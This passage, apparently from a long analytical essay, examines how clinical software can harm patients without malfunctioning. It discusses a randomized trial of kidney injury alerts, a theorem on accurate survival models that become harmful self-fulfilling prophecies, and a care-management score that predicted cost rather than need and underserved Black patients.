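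Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested these alerts on 6,030 inpatients at six hospitals in the Yale New Haven Health System. The records software automatically enrolled patients whose creatinine rose by 0.3 milligrams per decilitre within 48 hours, or to 1.5 times its lowest level in the previous week. For a random half of these patients, a pop-up appeared whenever a clinician who could write orders opened the chart. The clinician could use it to add the diagnosis to the patient's problem list or open a menu of tests. For the other half, the software recorded the alert without showing it to anyone.

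Clinicians responded to the alert, but only slightly. Within a day they had ordered an intravenous drip for 38.4 percent of patients with alerts and 34.8 percent of those without, and a urine test for 17.0 percent compared with 14.9 percent. By the end of the stay they had recorded the diagnosis for 70 percent compared with 63 percent.

The patients with alerts were no better off. Within 14 days, 21.3 percent of them had died, received dialysis or had their kidney injury worsen, compared with 20.9 percent of those without alerts. The relative risk was 1.02 (95 percent confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13), so the true effect could range from a modest benefit to a modest harm. The researchers had decided in advance that a one-fifth reduction would justify interrupting doctors, and the interval excludes a benefit that large.

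A malfunction does not plausibly explain this result. Eleven of the 6,030 patients did not have the injury, because the laboratory had reported creatinine values that it later revised downward, but the software applied its rule correctly to the values it received. Alerting stopped for two weeks during a software upgrade, and the researchers excluded patients from that period.

### The deaths at two hospitals

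Two of the six hospitals were smaller, suburban, non-teaching hospitals. At these two, 59 of 379 patients with alerts (15.6 percent) died within 14 days, compared with 33 of 386 without alerts (8.6 percent). The relative risk was 1.82 (confidence interval 1.22 to 2.72), compared with 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06) at the four teaching hospitals. Based on the death rates in their control groups, the non-teaching hospitals had about 27 more deaths than expected among patients with alerts, and the teaching hospitals had about 27 fewer. These differences cancelled out, so the overall death rate was 8.9 percent in both groups.

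There are good reasons to take the excess seriously. An *interaction test* estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap this large between two groups of hospitals if the alert had the same effect in both, which here was about 1 time in 1,000. The control group's death rate matched the 8.6 percent that the same two hospitals had recorded two years before the trial, so a lucky control group does not explain the excess. Wilson and colleagues had also decided to compare the hospitals before they switched on the alerts at either of these two.

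However, the researchers had planned to compare the six hospitals individually, and divided them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. The planned comparison gave a probability of 0.05, which is borderline. There are 15 ways to pick two hospitals out of six, so if the researchers had searched for the worst pair, a rough correction would raise 1 in 1,000 to about 15 in 1,000. That correction may be too harsh, since teaching status is a more natural way to divide hospitals than picking an arbitrary pair. But the researchers also examined several outcomes and patient characteristics, each another chance for a false positive.

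There were only 92 deaths at the two hospitals. Adjusting for differences between the patients, such as age and severity of illness, lowered the relative risk from 1.82 to 1.58, with an interval of 1.08 to 2.31, so some of the excess was probably because the alert group happened to have sicker patients. Even if the rest is real, two hospitals are too few to show that the absence of teaching caused it, because they may have had other things in common.

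The size of the excess is also hard to explain. Seven more patients in every 100 died, so if the alert caused these deaths by changing treatment, it must have changed the treatment of at least 7 in 100. Across all six hospitals, orders for drips rose by less than 4 in 100 and urine tests by about 2 in 100. Only the recording of the diagnosis rose by 7 in 100, and that would not in itself cause a death. The treatment changes may have been larger at the two small hospitals, or the harm may have come through something that nobody recorded.

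Wilson and colleagues looked for such a route. They first suspected that doctors were giving too much fluid, which can overload the heart and lungs, but accounting for fluids did not reduce the excess. The excess also did not shrink when they accounted for patients' medicines, consultations with kidney specialists, the type of clinician who saw the alert, or the number of other alerts in the record.

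That left some explanations the researchers could not test. The alert may have distracted clinicians from more important care or pushed them to do something unnecessary for fear of a lawsuit. The larger hospitals may have had safeguards, for example against wrong drug doses, that the smaller ones lacked. None of these explanations has been established. Wilson said there was no "one clear culprit", as quoted in Medical Xpress's *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks*.

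The researchers call the finding "hypothesis generating", which seems right. They had been allowed to enrol patients without consent on the assumption that the risk was minimal, and they write that this assumption "proved incorrect". That goes further than their evidence, because the trial does not establish that the alert caused any of the deaths. The deaths are still a strong reason to run another trial in small hospitals.

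### What other kidney trials found

No other trial has repeated the comparison between teaching and non-teaching hospitals, but others have tested whether kidney alerts save lives. The same lead researcher had run an earlier trial at a single American hospital, where the doctor and the pharmacist received the alert by pager. The alert changed neither treatment nor outcomes, according to *A narrative review of the impact of interventions in acute kidney injury*.

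In *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) sent messages to the mobile phones of doctors at a teaching hospital in Nanjing. The messages gave general treatment advice, such as stopping unnecessary drugs that damage the kidneys.

| Trial | Patients | Drips ordered, with and without alert | Deaths, with and without alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| One US hospital, 2015 | 2,393 | not available | 7.7% and 7.1% (14 days) |
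| Six Yale hospitals, 2021 | 6,030 | 38.4% and 34.8% (1 day) | 8.9% and 8.9% (14 days) |
| Nanjing, 2024 | 2,208 | 82.6% and 61.8% (2 days) | 35.6% and 34.0% (28 days) |

The Nanjing doctors changed their practice a great deal, giving new intravenous fluids to 21 more patients in every 100 and halving the use of anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can damage the kidneys. Yet kidney function, dialysis and deaths did not differ significantly between the groups. This is further evidence that fluids do not explain the excess deaths at Yale, since a much larger increase in fluids at Nanjing did not produce a comparable excess. However, the two trials had different kinds of patients, and the Nanjing researchers had to exclude more than half of those they had randomized.

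The Yale group's next trial tested a more specific alert, which directed doctors' attention to particular medicines (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023, *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*). Doctors in the alert group were 26 percent more likely to stop one class of these medicines, proton-pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid.

*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients, including all four of these trials. The relative risk of death with an alert was 0.96 (interval 0.89 to 1.03), so alerts did not clearly reduce or increase deaths on average. The injury progressed in 173 patients per 1,000 with an alert, compared with 190 without one, a relative risk of 0.91 (0.84 to 0.99).

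Chen and colleagues call the second result premature. It comes from five studies and depends on the nonrandomized ones. The benefit was larger when the alert came with advice on treatment, which makes sense, because a doctor who gets only an alert learns that something is wrong but not what to do.

They also found more dialysis with alerts, 68 patients in 1,000 compared with 59 without them, though they rate the certainty of this finding as very low. Alerts led to more consultations with kidney specialists, who may have started dialysis earlier. The additional dialysis could have been either timely care or unnecessary treatment.

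### The case for alerts

Kidney alerts may help less than most alerts because doctors have few effective treatments for the injury once they notice it. The hospitals in the Yale trial may also have already recognized the injury so well that an alert added little, as NephJC (2021), an online journal club for kidney specialists, suggested.

The record for prescribing alerts looks much better. In *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025) reviewed 69 studies of alerts for problems such as excessive doses, allergies and abnormal laboratory results. Of these, 58 reported better prescribing. Eleven studies examined patients' outcomes, and seven of them found a benefit, such as fewer falls, less kidney damage or a shorter hospital stay. One of the 11 found harm, a rise in surgical infections that its researchers considered within acceptable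 limits.

The review provides substantial evidence that alerts change what doctors prescribe, but weaker evidence that patients benefit. Most of the 69 studies did not measure patient outcomes. Fifty-six compared prescribing before and after the alert was introduced, and only 12 of those allowed for seasonal changes. Of the 13 randomized trials, eight reported better prescribing. One of those eight was Strom's hard-stop trial, which the ethics board stopped. It met the review's criterion because the alert improved prescribing as Strom's team had defined it.

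Some prompts are meant only to improve prescribing. *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia* (Gohil, 2024) tested prompts meant to reduce the overuse of broad antibiotics. According to the American Pharmacists Association's *Electronic prompts could improve antibiotic selection for pneumonia*, the prompts cut the days of such treatment by 28.4 percent, while patients' length of stay and the time until transfer to intensive care did not change. These outcomes served as a check that the improvement did not harm patients, a check that the hard stop failed.

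### What a trial detects that software testing cannot

An alert malfunctions when it does not follow its rule, for example when it does not fire for a drug combination on its list. A tester can find this by entering a test order and comparing the result with the rule. Something close to a malfunction occurred in Nanjing, where the alert system could not properly screen out patients who did not qualify for the trial. Li and colleagues could find this by checking patients' records against the entry criteria, without knowing whether any patient had recovered.

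No such test would have found the delays in Philadelphia. If a tester orders warfarin for an imaginary patient who is taking the antibiotic, the block appears and the software passes. The test doesn't cover what happens next, when a real patient runs into trouble because the prescriber is supposed to telephone and doesn't.

A randomized trial of outcomes compares the total risk of harm with the software and without it. It therefore includes harm without failure, even when nobody has guessed how the harm might arise. Randomization also separates the alert's effect from everything else that changes in a hospital. In one study of 64,512 patients, deaths among those with kidney injury fell from 10.2 to 9.4 percent after doctors received a support program, but as Wilson and colleagues note, care may have been improving anyway. (Against that, deaths among patients without kidney injury did not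 fall.)

Such trials need many patients and take a long time. The Yale trial took nearly two years to enrol 6,030 patients, and it was designed to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction in the combined outcome. To have the same chance of detecting a 10 percent relative increase in deaths, from 8.9 to 9.8 percent, a trial would need about 45,000 patients, more than all 13 studies in the meta-analysis enrolled together. The effect of a delay that injures 1 patient in 10,000, like the one in the invented drug-order example, would be too small to detect in practice.

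A trial can also miss harm if the researchers measure the wrong thing. The hard stop worked well on its main measure, and only separate monitoring revealed the delays. Outside monitors reviewed the Yale trial's data four times but did not break down the results by hospital, so they could easily have missed an excess of deaths at the two smallest hospitals.

A trial also may not show how an alert causes harm, as the Yale researchers found, which makes it hard to know what to change. Strom argued that hospitals should test alerts like any other treatment, because alerts have side effects too. He pointed out that regulators required evidence of benefit from drug makers but not from companies that sell hospital software.

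Alerts are harder to test than drugs because an alert about one patient can take a doctor's attention away from another. At Yale, the same doctors treated patients with and without alerts. If the alerts distracted them, patients in the control group may have been harmed too, and comparing the groups would understate the harm. Researchers can avoid this by randomizing whole hospitals, but they then need many more than six.

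## Accurate survival predictions that lead to harmful treatment decisions

Hospitals usually judge a prediction model by checking how well its predictions match what later happens to patients, which is cheaper than running a randomized trial. A model can pass this check because its use has harmed patients. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) proved this for a simple kind of model and worked out when it happens.

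### Two measures of accuracy

*Discrimination* is how well a model ranks people who have an outcome above those who do not. The usual measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"). For survival predictions, the AUC is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen survivor a higher chance of surviving than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

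*Calibration* is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated model gives patients a 60 percent chance of survival, about 60 in 100 of them survive. Halving all of that model's predictions would ruin its calibration but leave the ranking of patients and the AUC unchanged. Researchers assess calibration much less often than discrimination.

### The radiotherapy example

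Van Amsterdam and colleagues begin with a hypothetical medical centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer, because the treatment has side effects. The centre decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest, assuming the side effects are worth bearing for them. Researchers use the centre's records, in which every patient had radiotherapy, to build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Fast-growing tumours kill sooner, so the model correctly predicts a lower chance of survival for these patients, and the centre stops giving them radiotherapy.

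However, fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy. The centre is now withholding radiotherapy from the patients it would help and giving it to those it doesn't help. More of the patients with fast-growing tumours die within six months. This widens the survival gap between the two groups, so the model's ranking looks better than before.

Doctors sometimes use predictions in this way. In small cell lung cancer, for example, the Manchester score is meant to spare patients with a poor prognosis from aggressive treatment that is expected to be futile.

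### The theorem

The theorem concerns a single yes-or-no feature X, such as whether a tumour is fast-growing, which divides patients into two groups. There is one treatment and one outcome Y, which is 1 if the patient survives. Doctors treat a group if its predicted survival is above a threshold.

The result depends on three assumptions: doctors treated either everyone or no one before they had the model, they treat one group and not the other once they have it, and the proportion of patients in each group stays the same.

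Write p_old and p_new for probabilities before and after doctors start using the model. Its use is *harmful* to group x if that group's survival falls:

p_new(Y = 1 | X = x) < p_old(Y = 1 | X = x)

The model is *self-fulfilling* if its discrimination does not fall:

AUC_new ≥ AUC_old

A *harmful self-fulfilling prophecy* meets both conditions. The theorem is that, under the three assumptions, a "non-trivial subset" of models does so. A model is always self-fulfilling if the treatment never lowers survival in either group. Using a model is harmful if doctors then stop treating a group that the treatment helped, or start treating a group that it hurts.

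The proof depends on whose care changes. If doctors used to treat everyone and now treat only the group with the better prognosis, care has changed only for the other group. If the treatment was helping that group, its survival falls further behind, and patients become easier to rank.

The name "self-fulfilling" is a little misleading. If doctors used to treat nobody and now treat the patients with the best prospects, an effective treatment also widens the survival gap between those patients and the rest. This raises the AUC, but nobody is worse off. The predicted percentages don't have to come true either, as the next example shows.

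### Withdrawing a treatment that works

Suppose a hospital has 100 patients in group A and 100 in group B. With treatment, 60 percent of A and 72 percent of B survive, and without it only 20 percent of A survive. Doctors have always treated everyone, so the model correctly predicts the survival rates with treatment. The hospital then decides to treat only patients whose predicted survival is above 65 percent, which excludes group A.

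With only two groups, the AUC is the average of the *sensitivity* and the *specificity*, as van Amsterdam and colleagues show in the 2023 preprint of their paper. The sensitivity here is the share of survivors who were in B, the group with the better prediction, and the specificity is the share of deaths that were in A.

Before: ½ × 72/132 + ½ × 40/68 = ½ × (0.545 + 0.588) = 0.57

After: ½ × 72/92 + ½ × 80/108 = ½ × (0.783 + 0.741) = 0.76

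Forty more patients die, and the AUC rises from 0.57 to 0.76.

A hospital would probably not adopt a model with an AUC of 0.57, but the same thing can happen with a better model. Suppose 90 percent of B survive with treatment, and A's survival is 40 percent with treatment and 20 percent without. When doctors stop treating A, the AUC rises from a respectable 0.77 to 0.85. The proofs don't depend on how well the model discriminated on past data, so a high AUC on that data doesn't rule out harm.

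### Introducing a treatment that works

Now suppose another hospital has treated nobody, and 20 percent of patients in group A and 70 percent in group B survive. The hospital uses its model to find the patients in most danger and treats everyone with a predicted survival below 50 percent. Survival in group A rises to 60 percent.

Before: ½ × 70/90 + ½ × 80/110 = ½ × (0.778 + 0.727) = 0.75

After: ½ × 70/130 + ½ × 40/70 = ½ × (0.538 + 0.571) = 0.55

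Forty fewer patients die, and the model now ranks patients hardly better than chance. If this hospital monitors the model for a drop in AUC, it may well withdraw it, even though using it prevents 40 deaths. With the same check, the other hospital will keep a model whose use causes 40 more deaths.

A hospital can interpret the change correctly if it knows which patients it treated before. The following table condenses one by van Amsterdam and colleagues and holds only under the theorem's assumptions.

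| Patients treated under the model | Patients treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those likely to do well | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Those likely to do well | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those at high risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those at high risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

They recommend it only for working out afterwards whether a model that a hospital adopted without proper evaluation did any harm.

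### What calibration reveals

Calibration is more informative in these examples. At the hospital that withdrew treatment, the model still predicts 60 percent survival for group A, but only 20 percent survive. At the hospital that introduced treatment, the model predicts 20 percent survival, but 60 percent survive. Both models are wrong by 40 percentage points, so only the direction of the error distinguishes harm from benefit. More deaths than predicted suggest harm, provided nothing else has changed.

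The change in a group's survival is the change in its treatment multiplied by the effect of the treatment. Let π be 1 if doctors treat group x and 0 if they do not, and let Y₁ and Y₀ be the outcomes with and without treatment:

change in survival = (π_new − π_old) × [p(Y₁ = 1 | x) − p(Y₀ = 1 | x)]

For group A, this gives (0 − 1) × (0.6 − 0.2) = −0.4 at the first hospital and (1 − 0) × (0.6 − 0.2) = +0.4 at the second. A model that was well calibrated before deployment stays well calibrated only if the product is zero for every group, meaning that either the group's treatment did not change or the treatment made no difference to its survival. This is the paper's second theorem, and van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions.

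"Useless" is too strong, because the theorem covers only the outcome that the model predicts. In the formal version of the radiotherapy example, the treatment does not help patients with slow-growing tumours. If the centre had stopped giving it to them, survival and calibration would have stayed the same, but they would have avoided the side effects, as intended.

The proof also relies on there being only two groups, each with its own prediction. A real model may predict the same 60 percent chance of survival for many different kinds of patient. If doctors withdraw a treatment that was helping some of these patients and hurting others, the changes in survival can cancel out. The model then stays well calibrated even though some patients die who would have lived with the treatment.

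Hospitals usually fix a poorly calibrated model by updating it with recent data, which can make the harm permanent. After an update, the model at the first hospital predicts 20 percent survival for group A. That is now accurate and the AUC is still 0.76, so the model passes both tests, but doctors still don't treat group A. The new data contain no sign that 60 percent of these patients could have survived with treatment.

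Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, using a hypothetical model for ECMO, in which a machine takes over the work of the lungs. A hospital refuses ECMO to anyone whose predicted survival is below 10 percent. The model predicts 9 percent survival for patients with lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they go without ECMO and die. After retraining on data that include these deaths, the model predicts 0 percent survival for such patients.

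Updating the model can also undo a benefit. At the second hospital, the new model predicts 60 percent survival for group A, which is above the cut-off of 50 percent. If doctors keep following the rule, they stop treating group A, and its survival falls back to 20 percent.

### Whether the model was correct

Whether the first hospital's model still works correctly depends on its specification. If it is supposed to predict survival under the care described in the records, 60 percent is still correct for group A, and the deaths are harm that occurred without the model failing. If it is supposed to predict the survival of the hospital's current patients, it becomes wrong as soon as doctors act on it, even though its code has not changed.

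The first reading better matches how researchers build these models, which they fit to past records and test against past outcomes. But the specification is often missing. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) observe in *The risks of risk assessment* that researchers presenting new models seldom state exactly how the predictions are meant to support treatment decisions.

### How far the assumptions hold

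The least realistic assumption is that doctors used to treat everyone or no one. Usually they have treated some patients more intensively than others, and the model's predictions reflect the results. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a model from the 1990s that predicted deaths from pneumonia so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. It predicted a low risk for patients with asthma, who had done well because hospitals had often given them effective intensive care. Sending them home would probably have killed some of them. Deaths would then have risen in a group that the model ranked as low-risk, which would probably have lowered the AUC, so monitoring the AUC would have had some chance of catching the mistake.

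The theorem also requires doctors to follow the threshold strictly, but the result doesn't depend on this. If doctors at the first hospital ignored the rule for a random half of group A, 40 percent of the group would survive, and the AUC would still rise, from 0.57 to 0.66.

A more serious problem for anyone using the table is that the AUC may rise or fall because a hospital has begun to admit different patients or has adopted a new drug. The user would then draw a confident conclusion from the table about the wrong cause.

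To find out how large the effect might be, van Amsterdam and colleagues simulated many combinations of group size, prognosis and treatment effect. Harmful self-fulfilling prophecies appeared even when treatment effects weren't extreme, and also when the treatment helped one group and hurt the other. In some of these cases, the AUC rose by more than 0.1. The simulations can't show how often the problem occurs in hospitals.

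### Life support after cardiac arrest

The closest real cases come from intensive care, though doctors make most of the predictions there by interpreting tests. When a patient remains in a coma after a cardiac arrest, doctors use brain tests to judge whether he is likely to recover. If the outlook is poor, they and the family may decide to withdraw life support, and the patient dies.

Mertens, King and colleagues (2021) point out in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* that when doctors withdraw treatment because tests predict a poor outcome, nobody can learn whether the prediction was right. A patient who would have recovered and one who would not both die, and both deaths count as correct predictions. If the tests wrongly predict a good outcome, treatment continues and the mistake becomes visible. Doctors therefore get reliable feedback only on optimistic predictions.

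Errors in an established test can also hide errors in a new one. Even if researchers hide the new test's results from the treating doctors, the doctors may still withdraw life support on the basis of the established test. If both tests are wrong about the same patient, his death then counts as evidence for the new one. Mertens and colleagues cite an estimated false positive rate of 7.7 percent for one established test. Many studies don't hide the results of the test they are evaluating from the treating doctors, and in a review of 73 studies, only nine reported doing so.

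Some evidence suggests that these errors are common. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* covers 2,391 comatose survivors, of whom 1,431 died after doctors limited or withdrew life support. A panel of 38 experts reviewed these deaths and thought that 913 of the patients, or 63.8 percent, had a chance of recovery. That share is alarming, but it is based on the experts' opinions, and "a chance" may mean a small one.

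The best check on poor prognoses is to follow patients who stay on life support despite them. *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* reports that one hospital group did this and found no unexpected late recoveries. This is reassuring about that group's methods, which combined several kinds of test and in most cases at least seven days of observation, but it is weaker evidence about hospitals that decide sooner. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a review of research on severe brain injury, found that withdrawal often came within days of admission. It also cites cases in which doctors delayed withdrawal for organ donation and the patients recovered well.

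These cases show that a prediction can influence treatment in a way that hides the prediction's errors. They don't show that a deployed statistical model has harmed patients while its AUC did not fall, and van Amsterdam and colleagues don't identify one that has. Ian Simpson of the University of Edinburgh, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms*, said such models were not yet widely used in Britain's National Health Service. He considered the problem less serious for diagnostic software, which identifies a condition the patient already has.

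His colleague Ewen Harrison thought British developers already faced these issues. He imagined a hospital that predicts how well patients will recover after knee replacement and, because physiotherapy is scarce, reserves intensive physiotherapy for those with the best predicted recovery. The others recover slowly, which seems to confirm the predictions.

### Predicting the outcome under each treatment

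The most direct remedy is to have the model estimate how each patient would fare both with and without the treatment, which researchers call *prediction under intervention*. At the first hospital, such a model would put group A's predicted survival at 60 percent with treatment and 20 percent without. If group B's figures were 72 and 70 percent, doctors with too few places would see that they should treat A.

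The first hospital can't get the 20 percent from its own records. Its doctors treated everyone, so no method of analysis could recover what happens to untreated patients. The hospital would need data from elsewhere, ideally from a randomized trial of the treatment, but such trials are often small and exclude many of the patients doctors see.

Most records contain both treated and untreated patients, but the two groups differ in other ways. These differences affect the predictions of a heart disease model built from the records of more than 400,000 New Zealanders. Van Geloven and colleagues report that it predicts an 11 percent risk over five years for a certain woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medicine. If a user changes only the medicine entry, to show that she doesn't take it, her predicted risk falls to 8 percent. The medicine almost certainly isn't hurting her. Doctors prescribe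 it to people who already have a higher risk, for example because of past high blood pressure that the model doesn't include.

Leaving treated patients out of the data doesn't solve the problem, because the untreated patients were healthier to begin with. Researchers make a similar mistake when they study only treated patients. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes on ECMO. All 58 included only patients who had received ECMO, yet 11 were meant to help doctors decide whether to start it.

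Statistical methods can correct for such differences. One method gives extra weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for people like them, which makes the treated and untreated groups comparable. But this works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and hospital records are unlikely to. The result is also hard to check, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) tests its predictions mainly by assuming that its estimates of the treatment effects are correct, and acknowledges that evaluation without this circularity "remains challenging".

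### Other safeguards

Van Amsterdam and colleagues think the best test is a trial that randomizes caregivers, as the Philadelphia trial did. Balcarcel and colleagues also favour trials, but warn that the model may be out of date by the time a trial ends.

A hospital that can't run a trial can at least track survival and treatment in each important group of patients. At the first hospital, this would have shown that group A's treatment had stopped and its survival had fallen by 40 points. Changes in real hospitals are usually smaller and easier to confuse with other trends. Van Amsterdam and colleagues say that the monitoring American and European medicines regulators envisage focuses on predictive performance, which improved in their example.

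Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a test that hospitals could run before building a model at all. They would assign predictions to patients at random and see whether the outcomes differ. In the simplest case, if p and q are the outcome rates under the two predictions, the number of patients needed for each prediction is

N = 3.841 × [2(p + q) − (p + q)²] / [2(p − q)²]

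N is only 12 for survival rates of 60 and 20 percent, but about 750 for rates of 60 and 55 percent. Both figures are optimistic, because the formula puts the expected result at the edge of statistical significance, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. The test also compares averages, so it could miss a prediction that helps one group and hurts another.

The ethical problem is more serious, because some doctors would act on invented prognoses for real patients. Gower-Winter and Krempl recognize that such experiments may be unethical in medicine. Intensive care researchers have the milder option of delaying the decision to withdraw life support. In the trial described in *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, doctors may not withdraw it because of a presumed poor outcome until a formal assessment at 72 hours. The doctor who makes that assessment doesn't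 know which treatment the patient received and gives no advice on withdrawal.

Catherine Menon of the University of Hertfordshire, another expert who responded to the paper, called for human oversight of these models. Oversight would help if the doctors knew that fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. But people were already in charge in the radiotherapy example, where the medical centre chose the policy and its doctors carried it out. They lacked an estimate of how each patient would fare without the treatment.

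## A health-care score that predicted cost instead of need

American hospitals used a score to choose patients for extra care. The score predicted how much each patient would cost instead of how much care they needed, whereas the survival models in the previous section predicted something doctors wanted to know. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, even though the score predicted both groups' costs about equally well.

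### How hospitals used the score

Care-management programmes give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals want to offer them to the patients who will benefit most. Since benefit is hard to estimate, hospitals assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most and buy software to predict needs. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year.

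At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for the programme. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, their primary care doctor received information from the records and a prompt to consider enrolment.

Outsiders can rarely examine commercial software this closely. Obermeyer's team had the scores, the data that went into them, and the *target variable*, the quantity that developers train a model to predict. They also had the later medical records and bills of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients from 2013 to 2015. The model used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. Its target variable was the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

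### Equal costs, unequal illness

An accurate cost model can understate one group's needs. Suppose, using invented figures, that the health system spends $2,000 a year per chronic illness on white patients and $1,500 on Black patients. A white patient with three illnesses and a Black patient with four each cost $6,000, so an accurate model gives them the same score. If the programme takes everyone with a predicted cost above $7,000, a white patient with four illnesses qualifies (at $8,000), but a Black patient with the same illnesses does not.

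More generally, if spending per illness in a group is s, patients in that group with predicted cost R have on average

illnesses at score R = R / s

The smaller s is, the sicker a patient must be to reach a given score. This happens even if race isn't an input to the model, because last year's claims already reflect the lower spending. Making the model better at predicting cost wouldn't help.

The real data fit this explanation. At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and care for white patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The score was therefore well calibrated for cost in both groups. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients. When the team compared patients with the same specific illnesses, the difference was still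 $1,144.

Insurance cannot explain the difference, since everyone in the study had it. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may have trouble getting to a clinic or taking time off work, and that distrust of doctors or bias among doctors may also contribute. They cite a trial in which Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when randomly assigned to a Black doctor.

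Simple checks would have been misleading. Black patients cost more than white patients on average, $8,442 compared with $7,540, because they had more illnesses. They also made up 19.2 percent of the patients enrolled in the programme but only 11.9 percent of the sample, so a hospital that checked whether it had enrolled too few Black patients might have concluded that it was doing well.

### The comparison with measured health

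Comparing the health of Black and white patients who had the same score exposed the problem. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8.

A count of diagnoses can miss illnesses in people who see doctors less often, so the team also compared blood pressure and laboratory results. At the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. These results exist only for patients who were examined, but they don't depend on a recorded diagnosis. If Black patients' illnesses are more often undiagnosed, the true gap in health is wider than the count suggests.

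To estimate the effect on selection, the team simulated a fairer programme by replacing the healthiest white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients near the cut-off were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This is the study's best-known result, but it does not forecast what better software would achieve, because the simulation chose patients by the illnesses they turned out to have, which cannot be known in advance.

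The study establishes that equally sick patients had unequal access to the help, but it doesn't show how much the lost programme places damaged anyone's health. Obermeyer and colleagues say such programmes are widely considered effective, but the evidence from trials is mixed. Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, cite randomized trials in which programmes greatly reduced emergency visits and hospital stays, and others, including a well-known one in Camden, New Jersey, in which they did not.

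### Changing the target variable

The team then trained three models of its own on the same kind of data, changing only what each one predicted: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of active chronic illnesses. For the 3 percent of patients each model scored highest, the table shows their share of each outcome and how many of them were Black.

| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
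|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The change made the model worse at finding expensive patients, but hardly any worse at finding those with avoidable costs. Obermeyer and colleagues argue that avoidable costs are what matter here, because care programmes save money mainly by preventing medical crises, while increasing spending on primary care and help at home. If so, total cost was a poor target even for a hospital that only wanted to save money.

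The software's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patient records and confirmed the problem, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The maker and the researchers then replaced the cost target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and changed nothing else. The excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758. This is strong evidence that the target caused most of the gap, though the test used records, not patients who received care under the new score.

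### Whose statement of purpose counts

The people involved disagreed about what the software was supposed to do. Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group, sold it as Impact Pro. UnitedHealth said the researchers had confirmed that its cost model "was highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", according to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). If predicting cost was the specification, the software met it, and patients were harmed by losing care even though the software did not fail.

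New York's financial services and health regulators wrote to the company that the software "significantly underestimates health needs for black patients". They told the company to show that the product was not discriminatory or stop using it. Obermeyer and colleagues give the algorithm's "stated goal" as predicting complex health needs so that a programme can manage them. A product sold for that purpose does not perform its intended function if it ranks people by spending.

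Optum also blamed the way the hospital used the score. In a statement quoted in Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, the company said that the cost model was only one of many pieces of information for selecting patients, and that the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the patient. On this view, the software was correct and the hospital relied on it too heavily.

Doctors' knowledge does not seem to have corrected much of the bias at the hospital. Of the patients it enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with the 18.3 percent expected if it had enrolled patients at random within each band of scores. Obermeyer and colleagues say that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but a difference this small could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illnesses within each band would have raised the share to 26.9 percent.

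Each of the following requirements could serve as the specification, and the verdict changes with the choice.

| Requirement | Did the score meet it? |
|---|---|
| Predict next year's spending | Yes, about equally well for both groups |
| Do not use race as an input | Yes |
| Find patients with complex needs | Partly |
| Give equally ill patients equal scores, whatever their race | No |

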